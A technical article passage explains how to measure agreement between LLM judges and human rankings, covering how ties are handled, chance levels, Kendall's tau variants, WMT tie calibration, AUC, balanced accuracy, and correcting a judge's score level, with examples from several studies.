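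Strict agreement has the opposite weakness. Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks all the ties, about half of them in the order the human annotators chose. In the example, this would raise strict agreement from 60% to about 74%, although the random numbers carry no information about the outputs.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found this effect in data from WMT, an annual machine translation conference with a competition for automatic measures of translation quality. One measure in the study, GEMBA, uses an OpenAI model to score each translation and produces many ties. The GPT-3.5 version of GEMBA scored -0.344 on a correlation that counted those ties as errors, and about 0.15 when the ties were broken at random. These scores correspond to strict agreement of about 33% and about 57%.

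When ties are excluded, a judge can raise its agreement by tying on every difficult pair. If it ties 98 of 100 pairs and gets the other two right, it scores 100%. Deutsch and colleagues describe a similar loophole in WMT's 2022 competition. The organisers calculated a correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results. When a measure gave every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation was undefined and the sentence dropped out of the average. The average for one measure, MaTESe, therefore covered 773 sentences, while the average for another, Metric-X, covered 1,133. MaTESe had the higher average, but Metric-X did better on those 773 sentences, by 0.296 to 0.281.

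Half-credit agreement is harder to inflate. Breaking ties at random doesn't change it on average, and tying a pair raises the expected score only if the judge would otherwise have ordered that pair correctly less than half the time. This makes it the best single number for comparing judges that tie at different rates. It doesn't show how often each judge ties, though, which matters to anyone who needs the judge to choose between outputs.

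### What a guessing judge would score

Suppose a judge ignores what it reads and picks each score at random from k equally likely levels. Whatever score the first output gets, the second matches it with probability 1/k. When the scores differ, the human-preferred output is equally likely to have the higher or the lower one. The expected results are:

- strict agreement: (1 − 1/k) / 2
- relaxed agreement: (1 + 1/k) / 2
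- half-credit agreement: 1/2

On a five-point scale, then, guessing gives 40% strict and 60% relaxed agreement. With only "pass" and "fail", it gives 25% and 75%.

Real judges don't use all levels equally, and a judge that favours one score will tie more often by chance. If it gives each level i with probability p_i, the chance of a tie is Σp_i². For example, a judge that randomly gives 70% of outputs a 4, 15% a 3 and 15% a 5 ties on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5% of pairs. Its expected agreement is about 23% under strict inequality and 77% under relaxed inequality. A real judge with the same spread of scores would need well over 77% relaxed agreement to show that it recognises quality. An evaluator can estimate the chance level for any judge by repeatedly shuffling its scores among the outputs and recalculating the agreement.

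In the 100-pair example, the judge tied on 28% of pairs. A judge that tied equally often and guessed on the rest would average 36% strict and 64% relaxed agreement. The actual figures of 60% and 88% are both 24 points higher, and half-credit agreement is also 24 points above its chance level of 50%. Once the chance levels account for the tie rate, all three measures give the same margin above chance, (R − W) / 2N. Half-credit agreement has the advantage that its chance level is always 50%.

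### Scoring three outputs at once

Suppose people rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, and the judge scores them 4, 4 and 2. The judge tied A with B and correctly placed both above C. Counted by pairs, strict agreement is 2/3, relaxed agreement is 3/3, half-credit agreement is 2.5/3 (83%), and agreement with ties excluded is 2/2.

Whole-triplet agreement is all or nothing. The strict version requires s(A) > s(B) > s(C), where s(A) is the judge's score for A. The judge fails because it gave two of the outputs a score of 4. The relaxed version requires s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C), so the judge passes. For this triplet, switching from the strict to the relaxed version raises whole-triplet agreement from 0% to 100%, but pair-level agreement only from 67% to 100%.

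Two judges with the same pairwise agreement can also differ in whole-triplet agreement. Suppose one judge swaps the top two outputs in every triplet, and another orders two thirds of the triplets perfectly and the rest exactly backwards. Both get two thirds of all pairs right, but whole-triplet agreement is 0% for the first and 67% for the second. Someone who needs complete rankings would prefer the second judge, while someone who mainly needs to spot the worst output would prefer the first, because it always ranks that output last.

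If the judge scores each output separately, an evaluator only needs to check the two neighbouring pairs, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. With direct comparisons, the evaluator has to check all three pairs, because the judge can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

Longer rankings are much harder to match perfectly, so scores that require a perfect match can't be compared directly across rankings of different lengths. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether language models assign a higher probability to responses that people or other models had preferred, a measure they call ranking accuracy. When a prompt had more than two responses, they required the model to match the entire ranking. The 14 models they list matched between 1.2% and 3.5% of rankings on UltraFeedback,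 a dataset with four responses per prompt and preferences from GPT-4. The same models scored 45% to 53% on a test set with two responses per prompt. Random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time with four responses, which can be ranked in 24 ways, and 50% of the time with two. The models therefore did no better than guessing on UltraFeedback and about the same as guessing on the two-response test.

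#### Chance levels for whole triplets

A judge that guesses among k levels can score A, B and C in k³ equally likely ways. It passes the strict test only if the three scores are different and in the correct descending order. Each choice of three levels has exactly one such order, so the chance level is k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 divided by k³. On a five-point scale, this is 10 out of 125, or 8%.

Under the relaxed test, the judge can use the same level more than once. There are k(k + 1)(k + 2)/6 ways to choose three levels when repeats are allowed, and each has one non-increasing order. On a five-point scale, 35 of the 125 possible score triples pass, or 28%.

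| Levels | Pair, strict | Pair, relaxed | Triplet, strict | Triplet, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 3.7% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 8% | 28% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% | 12% | 22% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 16.2% | 17.2% |

As the number of levels grows, ties disappear and the strict and relaxed agreement rates expected from guessing converge to 50% for pairs and one in six for triplets. A judge with only two levels can never pass the strict triplet test. A whole-triplet agreement of 40% would therefore be a strong result for a judge that scores from 1 to 5 under the strict rule, but worse than guessing for a pass-or-fail judge under the relaxed rule.

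#### A judge that always gives the same score

A judge that gives every output a 4 scores 100% on relaxed agreement and 0% on strict agreement. Its half-credit agreement is 50%, and its agreement with ties excluded is undefined because no pairs remain. It also passes the relaxed test on every full triplet, because 4 ≥ 4 ≥ 4.

With three outputs there is a simple remedy, which is to let the judge tie neighbours but require it to score the best output strictly above the worst:

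s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C), and s(A) > s(C)

The constant judge now fails every triplet, while scores of 4, 4, 2 and 4, 2, 2 still pass. This rule makes sense when neighbouring outputs are close in quality but the outer two are clearly different, because a judge could reasonably tie neighbours but not the outer two. On a five-point scale, it also lowers a guessing judge's chance of passing from 28% to 24%, because the k cases where all three scores are equal no longer count as passes.

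The rule is still generous, because a pass-or-fail judge can reach 100% without ever separating all three outputs. A high score therefore shows that the judge recognises large differences and rarely reverses small ones. The remedy doesn't work for pair triplets, which have no middle output, so the evaluator has to use strict or half-credit agreement to detect a constant judge.

A rule of the same form is useful when people score an output on several criteria. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared scores for student essays, some of which had separate marks for criteria such as organisation and word choice. They ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. This rule doesn't require deciding how much each criterion is worth,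 but it can't rank two essays if each is better than the other on some criterion.

### Relaxing for human ties and small margins

"Relaxed" can also refer to the treatment of human ties or small differences between scores. These choices affect different pairs, so an evaluator needs to say which one applies.

#### When people tie

Because the measures above leave out pairs that people tied, a judge gets no credit for recognising that two outputs are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues use six translations to show how much this can matter. People scored them 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, one automatic metric scored them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another scored them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

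Six translations make 15 pairs, of which people ordered nine and tied six. On the nine ordered pairs, the first measure agrees with people on eight (89%) and the second on all nine (100%). The first also reproduces all six human ties, while the second reproduces none. Over all 15 pairs, the first agrees on 14 (93%) and the second on nine (60%).

Each of these last two figures is the share of all pairs that the judge either orders correctly or ties when people also tied them. If the 100-pair example also had 40 pairs that people tied, and the judge tied 15 of those, its accuracy with ties included would be (60 + 15) / 140, or 53.6%. That is lower than its strict agreement because it ranked one output above the other in most of the pairs that people tied.

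The right approach depends on the team's goal. If a team uses the judge to choose the best of several outputs, the second measure in the translation example is better because it always identifies the best output. If the team wants to know whether a new system is any better than the old one, the first measure is safer because the second can report differences that don't exist.

#### When a tie on either side counts as agreement

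A more lenient option is to count every tie as agreement, whichever rater calls it. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz et al., 2025) uses this option to compare two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge read pairs of AI-written job interviews and either chose the one that seemed less likely to be AI-generated or called a tie. The comparison had no human ranking, so the results show whether the judges agree but not whether either is right.

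The judges agreed least on interviews in which two AI agents had played the interviewer and the candidate. In each pair, GPT-4o had written one interview and Llama the other. The judges gave the same verdict 30.5% of the time, or 86.5% when a tie by either judge counted as agreement. Across the study's six types of comparison, strict agreement ranged from 30.5% to 76.5%, and relaxed agreement from 86.5% to 99%.

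De Baer and colleagues conclude that the judges agree well once one allows for their uncertainty. The counts behind the lowest relaxed agreement, 86.5%, don't support this. Each judge compared a pair of outputs for each of 100 job histories in both orders, making 200 comparisons. The judges gave the same verdict in 61 and opposite verdicts in 27. In the other 112, one judge called a tie while the other picked a winner. So both judges picked a winner in at most 88 comparisons, and they chose the same one in at most 61 of those, or 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the 86.5% comes from comparisons where only one judge picked a winner, which is not evidence that they agree. In the comparison with 99% relaxed agreement, the judges gave the same verdict in 153 cases and opposite verdicts in only two, so that result is sound however one treats the ties.

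#### When the judge's scores are close

Two of the judge's scores count as tied if they differ by at most a tolerance t. Let the judge's margin m be its score for the human-preferred output minus its score for the other. Strict agreement counts the pairs with m > t, and relaxed agreement counts the pairs with m ≥ −t.

Suppose a judge's margins on three pairs are 0.8, 0.03 and −0.02. With no tolerance, the judge orders two pairs correctly and reverses one, so strict and relaxed agreement are both 67%. With a tolerance of 0.05, the second and third pairs become ties, so strict agreement falls to 33% and relaxed agreement rises to 100%. A large enough tolerance will give any judge 0% strict agreement and 100% relaxed agreement, so an evaluator should choose the tolerance before looking at the results.

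A tolerance for the judge moves pairs from "right" and "reversed" to "tied" without changing N, whereas a minimum human margin removes pairs from the test.

Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022), in *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, used a tolerance to make the inequality stricter when they tested 12 automatic measures of how similar two sentences are in meaning. A measure earned a point only if it ordered two examples as people did and the gap between its scores exceeded a threshold, which they set at the fifth percentile of all scores. The threshold prevents a measure from earning points for tiny differences, such as one in the fifth decimal place.

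The tolerance for counting a tie has to suit the scale of the scores. When human annotators had tied on a prompt, Chen and colleagues' formula counted a model as right if the probabilities it gave the two responses differed by less than 0.01. The probability of any particular response of more than a few words is far below 0.01, so every pair would count as a tie on that scale, and including the human ties should have raised the models' accuracy. Instead it fell, for example from 42.1% to 36.4% for Zephyr 7B DPO. The other 13 models lost almost exactly the same proportion, about one seventh. This would happen if about one pair in seven were a human tie and the models got credit for almost none of them. The calculation probably used logarithms of the probabilities, which are convenient for such small numbers but can differ by tens or hundreds, so a tolerance of 0.01 would make almost nothing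 a tie.

For prompts without human ties, Chen and colleagues use the relaxed rule, defining a correct ranking with "greater than or equal to". This makes no practical difference in their case, because two responses almost never have exactly the same probability. With scores from 1 to 5, where ties are common, the same formula would give much higher agreement than "greater than".

### How agreement relates to rank correlation

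Many papers report a rank correlation instead of a percentage. Kendall's tau is the one most similar to triplet ranking agreement, because it also counts the pairs that two sets of scores put in the same or the opposite order. It runs from −1 (every pair in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order). Its variants differ mostly in how they handle ties, and Deutsch and colleagues list several that WMT's organisers have adopted. Three of these leave out pairs that the human annotators tied, and each of the three is a rescaled version of one of the measures above.

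| Variant | Formula | Equivalent to | Result in the 100-pair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | (R − W − T) / N | 2 × strict agreement − 1 | 0.20 |
| WMT 2013 | (R − W) / (R + W) | 2 × agreement with ties excluded − 1 | 0.67 |
| WMT 2014–2016 | (R − W) / N | 2 × half-credit agreement − 1 | 0.48 |

The last of these is also known as Somers' D when ties in the human labels are left out. It is a rescaled form of half-credit agreement. Doubling (R + T/2) / N and subtracting 1 gives (2R + T − N) / N, which equals (R − W) / N because N = R + T + W. A Somers' D of 0.48 can therefore be converted to half-credit agreement by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 74%.

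The same conversion doesn't work for the most widely used variant, Kendall's tau-b, which WMT adopted for 2021 and 2022. If H is the number of pairs that people tied and the judge did not, tau-b is

(R − W) / √((R + W + H)(R + W + T))

With the 40 human ties added earlier, of which the judge separated 25, tau-b is 48 / √(97 × 100), or 0.49. Without the counts of ties, a reader can't convert 0.49 back into a percentage of pairs. Huynh and colleagues chose tau-b because automated judges often use a narrower range of scores than people do, or give higher or lower scores overall. Tau-b depends only on the order of the scores, so these differences don't affect it unless they create new ties.

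These conversions also assume that the correlation and the percentage use the same pairs. Triplet ranking agreement compares only outputs for the same input. A correlation over all outputs also compares translations of different sentences, for example, so a judge can get a high correlation by giving lower scores to translations of hard sentences.

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, describe a measure from WMT's 2024 data that used only the source sentence, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Across all English–German translations, its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.262, which ranked it 13th out of 26 measures. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and not just their order. Among translations of the same sentence, the measure's correlation was zero.

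#### When the human label is yes or no

Sometimes people only label outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. The human-ordered pairs are then all the pairs with one output of each kind, and half-credit agreement equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting as one half. For example, if a judge gives two acceptable summaries a 5 and a 3, and two unacceptable ones a 3 and a 1, it gets three of the four pairs right and ties one, so both measures are 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. As with correlations, the match is exact only if both measures use the same pairs, and an AUC usually includes pairs of outputs for different inputs.

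*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to show what a single correlation can hide about automatic measures that score image captions. In the human-rated test sets, a quarter or more of the entries had the lowest possible human score, mostly because the caption plainly didn't belong to the image. Kendall's tau over all captions splits exactly into two parts. One depends on the AUC for separating these lowest-rated captions from the rest, and the other on how well the measure ranks the rest.

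On one of the test sets, Polaris, the first part supplied about 70% of the top measure's correlation. Recent measures all had an AUC of about 0.96 on this part, so they differed mainly in the second part. The first part also required little skill, since comparing the words of a caption with human-written captions, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.98 on a very similar task. An evaluator can split triplet results in the same way by reporting half-credit agreement separately for pairs that include an obviously bad output.

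Zhang and colleagues also report half-credit agreement directly, under the name "order accuracy". They take two captions for the same image, randomly split each caption's human ratings into two halves, and use the averages of the first half to set the human order. A measure gets 1 for the right order, one half for a tie and 0 for a reversal. They leave out pairs that are tied in the first half, and repeat the process over 20 random splits. The second half of the ratings can be scored in the same way to give a human score for comparison. Order accuracy could not separate any two of the eight best measures on two of the newer test sets, which have tens of thousands of ratings but only a few hundred pairs of captions for the same image with different human scores. It could on an older set with more than 14,000 such pairs.

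### Tie calibration and what came after it

WMT's changing formulas caused problems because the metrics tied at very different rates. In the 2022 English–German data, human annotators tied 53% of pairs, mostly because both translations had no errors. The GPT-4 version of GEMBA tied 70% of pairs, while Metric-X, which produces decimal scores, tied 0.7%. GEMBA ranked first of 18 metrics under tau-b and 15th under the formula that counts its ties as errors.

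Deutsch and colleagues proposed replacing these correlations with the accuracy that includes human ties. But measures like Metric-X would then miss nearly every human tie, so the researchers added a step called tie calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each measure. It tests every difference between two scores in the test data as a threshold, treats smaller differences as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

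Suppose annotators rated two of four pairs as ties, and the judge's scores for those pairs differ by 0.02 and 0.05. Annotators ordered the other two pairs. The judge orders one of these correctly, with a difference of 0.10, and reverses the other, with a difference of 0.30. Without a threshold, the judge is right on one pair in four. A threshold just above 0.05 makes it right on three. A threshold of 0.20 would also turn its one correct order into a tie, leaving it right on two, so tie calibration picks the lower threshold. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, set their threshold to match the experts' tie rate.

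With tie calibration, Metric-X came first on the English–German data with an accuracy of 60.5%, and GEMBA with GPT-4 came sixth with 57.3%. These accuracies are modest, given that a measure that tied every pair scored 53.4%. No measure can score lower than that after tie calibration, because a high enough threshold turns every pair into a tie. REUSE had a slightly negative tau-b, meaning that it reversed more pairs than it ordered correctly, and it still scored 53.4%. Readers need to know the share of human ties to interpret a tie-calibrated accuracy, because that share serves as the chance level.

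The best threshold may not carry over to new data. For Chinese–English translation, people tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for one year didn't work well for the other. Deutsch and colleagues argue that choosing the threshold on the test data is fair because every measure gets the same help. That is reasonable for a competition, but a company that wants to use a judge has to set the threshold in advance, so it should choose one on a separate sample and then measure agreement on new pairs.

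A threshold can also make ties non-transitive. If scores that differ by up to one point count as tied, outputs with scores of 1, 2 and 3 form two tied pairs, but the first and last are not tied. Pair-level agreement still works in this case, but whole-triplet agreement is harder to score because checking neighbouring pairs is no longer enough.

Tie calibration remained in use after 2023. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used it for the main ranking of how well 48 automated systems scored individual passages. WMT (2026) kept a task of this kind, which ranks systems by correlation, and added a separate one in which systems only label each passage as error-free or not. That distinction accounts for most of the human ties in the 2022 English–German data.

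Deutsch himself later pointed out, with Dilanni, that the accuracy measure treats a mistake about two nearly equal translations as being as serious as a mistake about a good one and a terrible one. So does every other agreement measure in this section. Suppose people score outputs A, B and C as 10, 9 and 1. One judge gives them 9, 10 and 1, and another gives them 10, 1 and 9. Each reverses one pair out of three, so both have a strict agreement of 67%. But the first judge only swapped two good outputs, while the second rated the worst output far above a good one.

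Their alternative is to calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between the judge's margins and the human margins, using only pairs of outputs for the same input. In this example, it is 0.98 for the first judge and −0.32 for the second. It also ranked the measures more plausibly on WMT's 2024 English–German data. A measure that uses only the translation, and so can't assess whether the meaning is right, came sixth out of 26 under tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th under the new method. In the 2023 English–German data, repeat human scores of the same translations came fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy but first and second under the new method.

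Weighting each pair by its human margin lets a single extreme score distort the result, which can't happen when every pair counts equally. It also assumes that a two-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale, and it can't be used when annotators rank outputs without scoring them. An evaluator who has human scores can get much of the benefit of weighting by listing the reversed pairs with their human margins, which shows whether the judge's mistakes are mostly on pairs that humans scored closely.

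## Reading order agreement beside per-item accuracy

Strict, relaxed and half-credit agreement use only the order of the scores, so a judge can do perfectly on them and still fail on per-item accuracy because its scores are too high, too low or too close together. But per-item accuracy can look good even when a judge can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

Suppose people score four answers to a question from 1 to 5, and a judge scores every answer one point lower.

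| Answer | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The judge matches none of the human scores, so its exact accuracy is 0%. But it orders all six pairs the same way the human scores do, so its strict agreement is 100%.

The opposite can happen when most outputs are good. Suppose people pass nine of ten answers to another question, and the judge passes all ten.

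| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 9 | 0 |
| Humans fail | 1 | 0 |

The judge's accuracy is 90%. The nine human-ordered pairs each contain the failed answer and one of the passed answers, and the judge ties all nine. Like any judge that gives every output the same verdict, it has 0% strict, 50% half-credit and 100% relaxed agreement. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* describes the reverse case, in which people fail 90% of outputs and the judge fails all of them. That judge's accuracy is also 90%, but its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is zero.

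The 90% depends on the mix of outputs. If people had passed only five of the ten answers, the same judge would have scored 50%. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against choosing pass-or-fail judges by accuracy for this reason. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because most responses were acceptable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is higher for Judge A (81% against 75%).

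For a pass-or-fail judge, balanced accuracy is the same thing as half-credit agreement. Let g be the share of good outputs that the judge passes and b the share of bad outputs that it fails. Given one good output and one bad one, the judge orders them correctly with probability gb. It ties them if it passes both, with probability g(1 − b), or fails both, with probability (1 − g)b. Half-credit agreement is therefore

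gb + ½[g(1 − b) + (1 − g)b] = (g + b) / 2

As with the AUC, the match is exact only if every good output is paired with every bad one.

### Which errors each measure detects

Suppose people score five answers 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer needs at least 7 to pass, so 40% of them pass. The table shows what happens when a judge makes different kinds of error.

| Judge's error | Judge's scores | Exact accuracy | Strict agreement | Judge's average minus humans' | Share passed |
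|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scale | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0% | 100% | −1 | 20% |
| Compressed scale | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 20% | 100% | 0 | 20% |
| Too lenient near the pass mark | 9, 8, 7, 3, 1 | 60% | 100% | +0.6 | 60% |
| Best two answers tied | 7, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 80% | 90% | −0.4 | 40% |
| Best two answers swapped | 7, 9, 5, 3, 1 | 60% | 90% | 0 | 40% |

The first three judges have perfect strict agreement but the wrong pass rate, while the last two have the right pass rate but can't pick the best answer. The judge that ties the top two answers has the highest exact accuracy of the five, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would choose it over the three with perfect strict agreement.

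Compression is easy to miss because it can leave both the order and the average unchanged. Comparing the spread of the two sets of scores tests for it directly. Here the judge's standard deviation is half the humans'. Strict agreement also detects compression once it produces ties. If the judge compressed its scores further, to 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4, three of the ten pairs would tie and strict agreement would fall to 70%.

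Exact accuracy also leaves out the direction of errors. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of yes-or-no criteria, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But its errors all lowered the scores it gave, so its average score was below the humans'. It still ranked the study's three systems in the same order as every annotator did.

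Cohen's kappa falls when the judge's pass rate differs from the humans', but only slightly if the difference is moderate. In a worked example in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, humans pass 50% of outputs and the judge passes 60%. Kappa is 0.400, compared with 0.408 for a similar coefficient that doesn't penalise the mismatch. Reporting the two pass rates shows the difference much more clearly.

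### When the order is roughly right and the pass rate is wrong

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) measured how far pass rates can drift. They used an existing survey in which US workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The scale ran from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 of these ratings with the scores of 33 judge set-ups from six families of language models. Each task had about five responses, so they could also check how the judges ordered them.

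Every set-up ordered responses better than chance, with a median half-credit agreement of 63.1%. But the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers accepted 61.1% of the responses.

| Judge | Half-credit agreement | Judge's average minus workers' | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training, one response at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | about 90% |
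| The same Qwen model, all responses to a task together | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the first Qwen set-up order responses almost equally well, but a researcher would conclude from one that AI output is hardly ever usable and from the other that it nearly always is. GPT-OSS-120B's average is almost right, but it still accepts 17 percentage points too many responses because its scores cluster near the pass mark, where a small error changes the verdict.

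Llama 3.3 70B is a real example of the judge that passes everything. It gave nearly every response an 8, so it scored one response above the other in only 5.1% of the pairs that humans had ordered. It matched the human order in 63.1% of the pairs it did separate, which gives strict agreement of about 3% and relaxed agreement of about 98%.

Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement over order is probably noise in the workers' ratings. Noise can't easily explain the differences in level, though, because random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. Most of the judges matched the workers' order less often than a simple statistical model that used only the words in each response, which reached 64.3% after training on 36,649 other ratings.

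#### Comparing different tasks

A judge can order the responses to every task correctly and still be wrong about which tasks AI does well. It could score every response to one task two points too low and every response to another two points too high, and its agreement within each task would still be perfect. Lyu and Thompson found thousands of pairs of tasks in which a judge ordered the responses within each task correctly but disagreed with the workers about which task had the higher average score.

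Improving a judge's ordering can weaken its agreement with workers on occupation averages, as happened with the two Qwen set-ups. Scoring all the responses to a task together, with a worked example in the instructions, raised half-credit agreement from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between the judge's and the workers' average scores for each occupation fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Scores given together mostly reflected each response's rank within its group, so they carried little information about whether the whole group was good. The workers' occupation averages were unreliable, so the exact correlations deserve little weight, but the same pattern appeared in a second set of tasks and workers, on criteria that Lyu and Thompson had fixed in advance.

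These errors could change the conclusions of a study about AI and jobs. Workers accepted most of the sampled responses in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.3%.

Agreement on a graded scale may not carry over to a yes-or-no question. In *RECITE* (2026), experts and a GPT-4o judge scored revised eligibility criteria from 0 to 4. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.69. When the question was whether a revision was acceptable, kappa was 0.29, although that estimate was very uncertain.

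### When the difference is the wrong size

A judge can correctly pick the better output but misstate how much better it is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on this point. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into code that people can read, though usually with meaningless names such as "param_1". Asjad had a language model add better names and comments, and the judge and the rater scored 20 functions from 1 to 5 before and after these changes.

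| Rater | Raw code | Improved code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the person each ranked the improved version higher in at least 18 of the 20 pairs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores. Most of the disagreement was about the raw code, which the judge rated nearly useless and the person rated mediocre. A paper that relied on this judge would report a much larger improvement than one that relied on the person.

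The agreement on order is weak evidence here, since almost any judge would prefer code with sensible names and comments. The level is also uncertain, because the human rater had no experience of reverse engineering and, when re-rating four pairs, repeated exactly the same score only a quarter of the time. Asjad doesn't assume that the human was right. Still, the judge's difference was larger than the human's in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the gap between the two raters is unlikely to be due to just a few examples.

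Judges can also understate the differences between good and bad work, even when they rank it much as people do. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark 1,400 scientific plots from a university physics course. The models' marks had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with human marks, but they were less spread out. Across whole submissions, the standard deviation of the models' marks was 15.0 percentage points, compared with 21.8 for the human marks.

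The best model also depended on the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.91, but missed the human total by an average of 6.6 marks out of 70. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower correlation, at 0.88, but missed by an average of 4.2 marks. A teacher might therefore choose Claude to rank students but Gemini to award marks.

### When judges agree with one another

Evaluators sometimes use several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement on the order of outputs doesn't establish what scores they deserve. Nine AI models were given 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three language models scored all 1,602 results from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

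The three judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.955. But the judges gave different average scores of 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. No model averaged 8 or more with the strictest judge, GPT-5.6-sol, while two did with each of the other judges. The judges called between 22.2% and 48.9% of results fully successful.

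Subtracting a constant from the lenient judges' scores wouldn't remove the disagreement. GPT-5.6-sol scored some models less than half a point below the other judges' average, but scored Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points below it. As a result, GPT-5.6-sol, which was also one of the nine models under test, ranked itself first, while the other two judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Judges can therefore disagree about first place, the position many readers care about most, even when W is 0.955.

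Because no person scored any of the results, the study can't show which judge's scores are at the right level, or whether scientists would agree with the order the judges share.

### Correcting the level

An evaluator can try to correct a judge that is too harsh or lenient. In the simplest case, the judge scores every output one point too low, and adding a point to each score raises its exact accuracy from 0% to 100% without changing its order. The usual method, called calibration, is to collect some human scores and fit a rule that converts the judge's scores to the human scale.

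*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 calibration methods with four judges and five datasets. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Most of the common methods never reverse the order of two scores, so they can't correct a pair that the judge ranked backwards.

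However, calibration can create ties. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), calibration turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s on a set of summaries, and the model's Kendall's tau with human scores fell from 0.62 to 0.54, presumably because those summaries then tied with others that already had a 4. An evaluator should therefore measure strict agreement again after calibrating.

#### A small error doesn't show that a judge can rank

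Yeadon and colleagues corrected the level by giving judges examples instead. Five language models marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, and the researchers averaged their marks. With no guidance, this average missed the human mark by 13.4 marks out of 100. Adding a marking guide reduced the error only to 12.9. Adding five human-marked scripts, chosen to range from weak to strong, reduced it to 3.2, less than half the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed.

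The guide and examples didn't improve the models' ordering of the essays. The rank correlation with human marks was 0.09 with no guidance and 0.03 with both, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The models seem to have learned from the examples which marks are typical, but not how to tell better essays from worse ones.

This result is not good evidence that the models can't rank essays, because the average rank correlation between two human markers was only 0.05, which left almost no shared order to reproduce. It does show that a small error can mean very little. The individual human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1. If the markers' judgments were almost unrelated, an average over five markers would have a standard deviation of about 6.1/√5, or 2.7 marks. Someone who gave every script the overall human average without reading it would then miss by only about 2 marks, which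 is less than the models' error.

With short physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues found that the level could get much worse while the order mostly survived. They gave the models wrong reference solutions, for example with a flipped sign or an answer ten times too large. The average error rose from 13% of the available marks, with no solution, to 32%. The rank correlation with human marks fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. (This correlation includes comparisons between answers to different questions.)

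#### Calibrating for the wrong quantity

Correcting the average doesn't necessarily correct the pass rate. Lyu and Thompson calibrated their judges until each judge's average score was within 0.003 points of the workers' average. When they applied the pass mark of 7 to the calibrated scores, the share of accepted responses was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibration for averages pulls uncertain scores towards the middle, so too few reach a pass mark above the middle.

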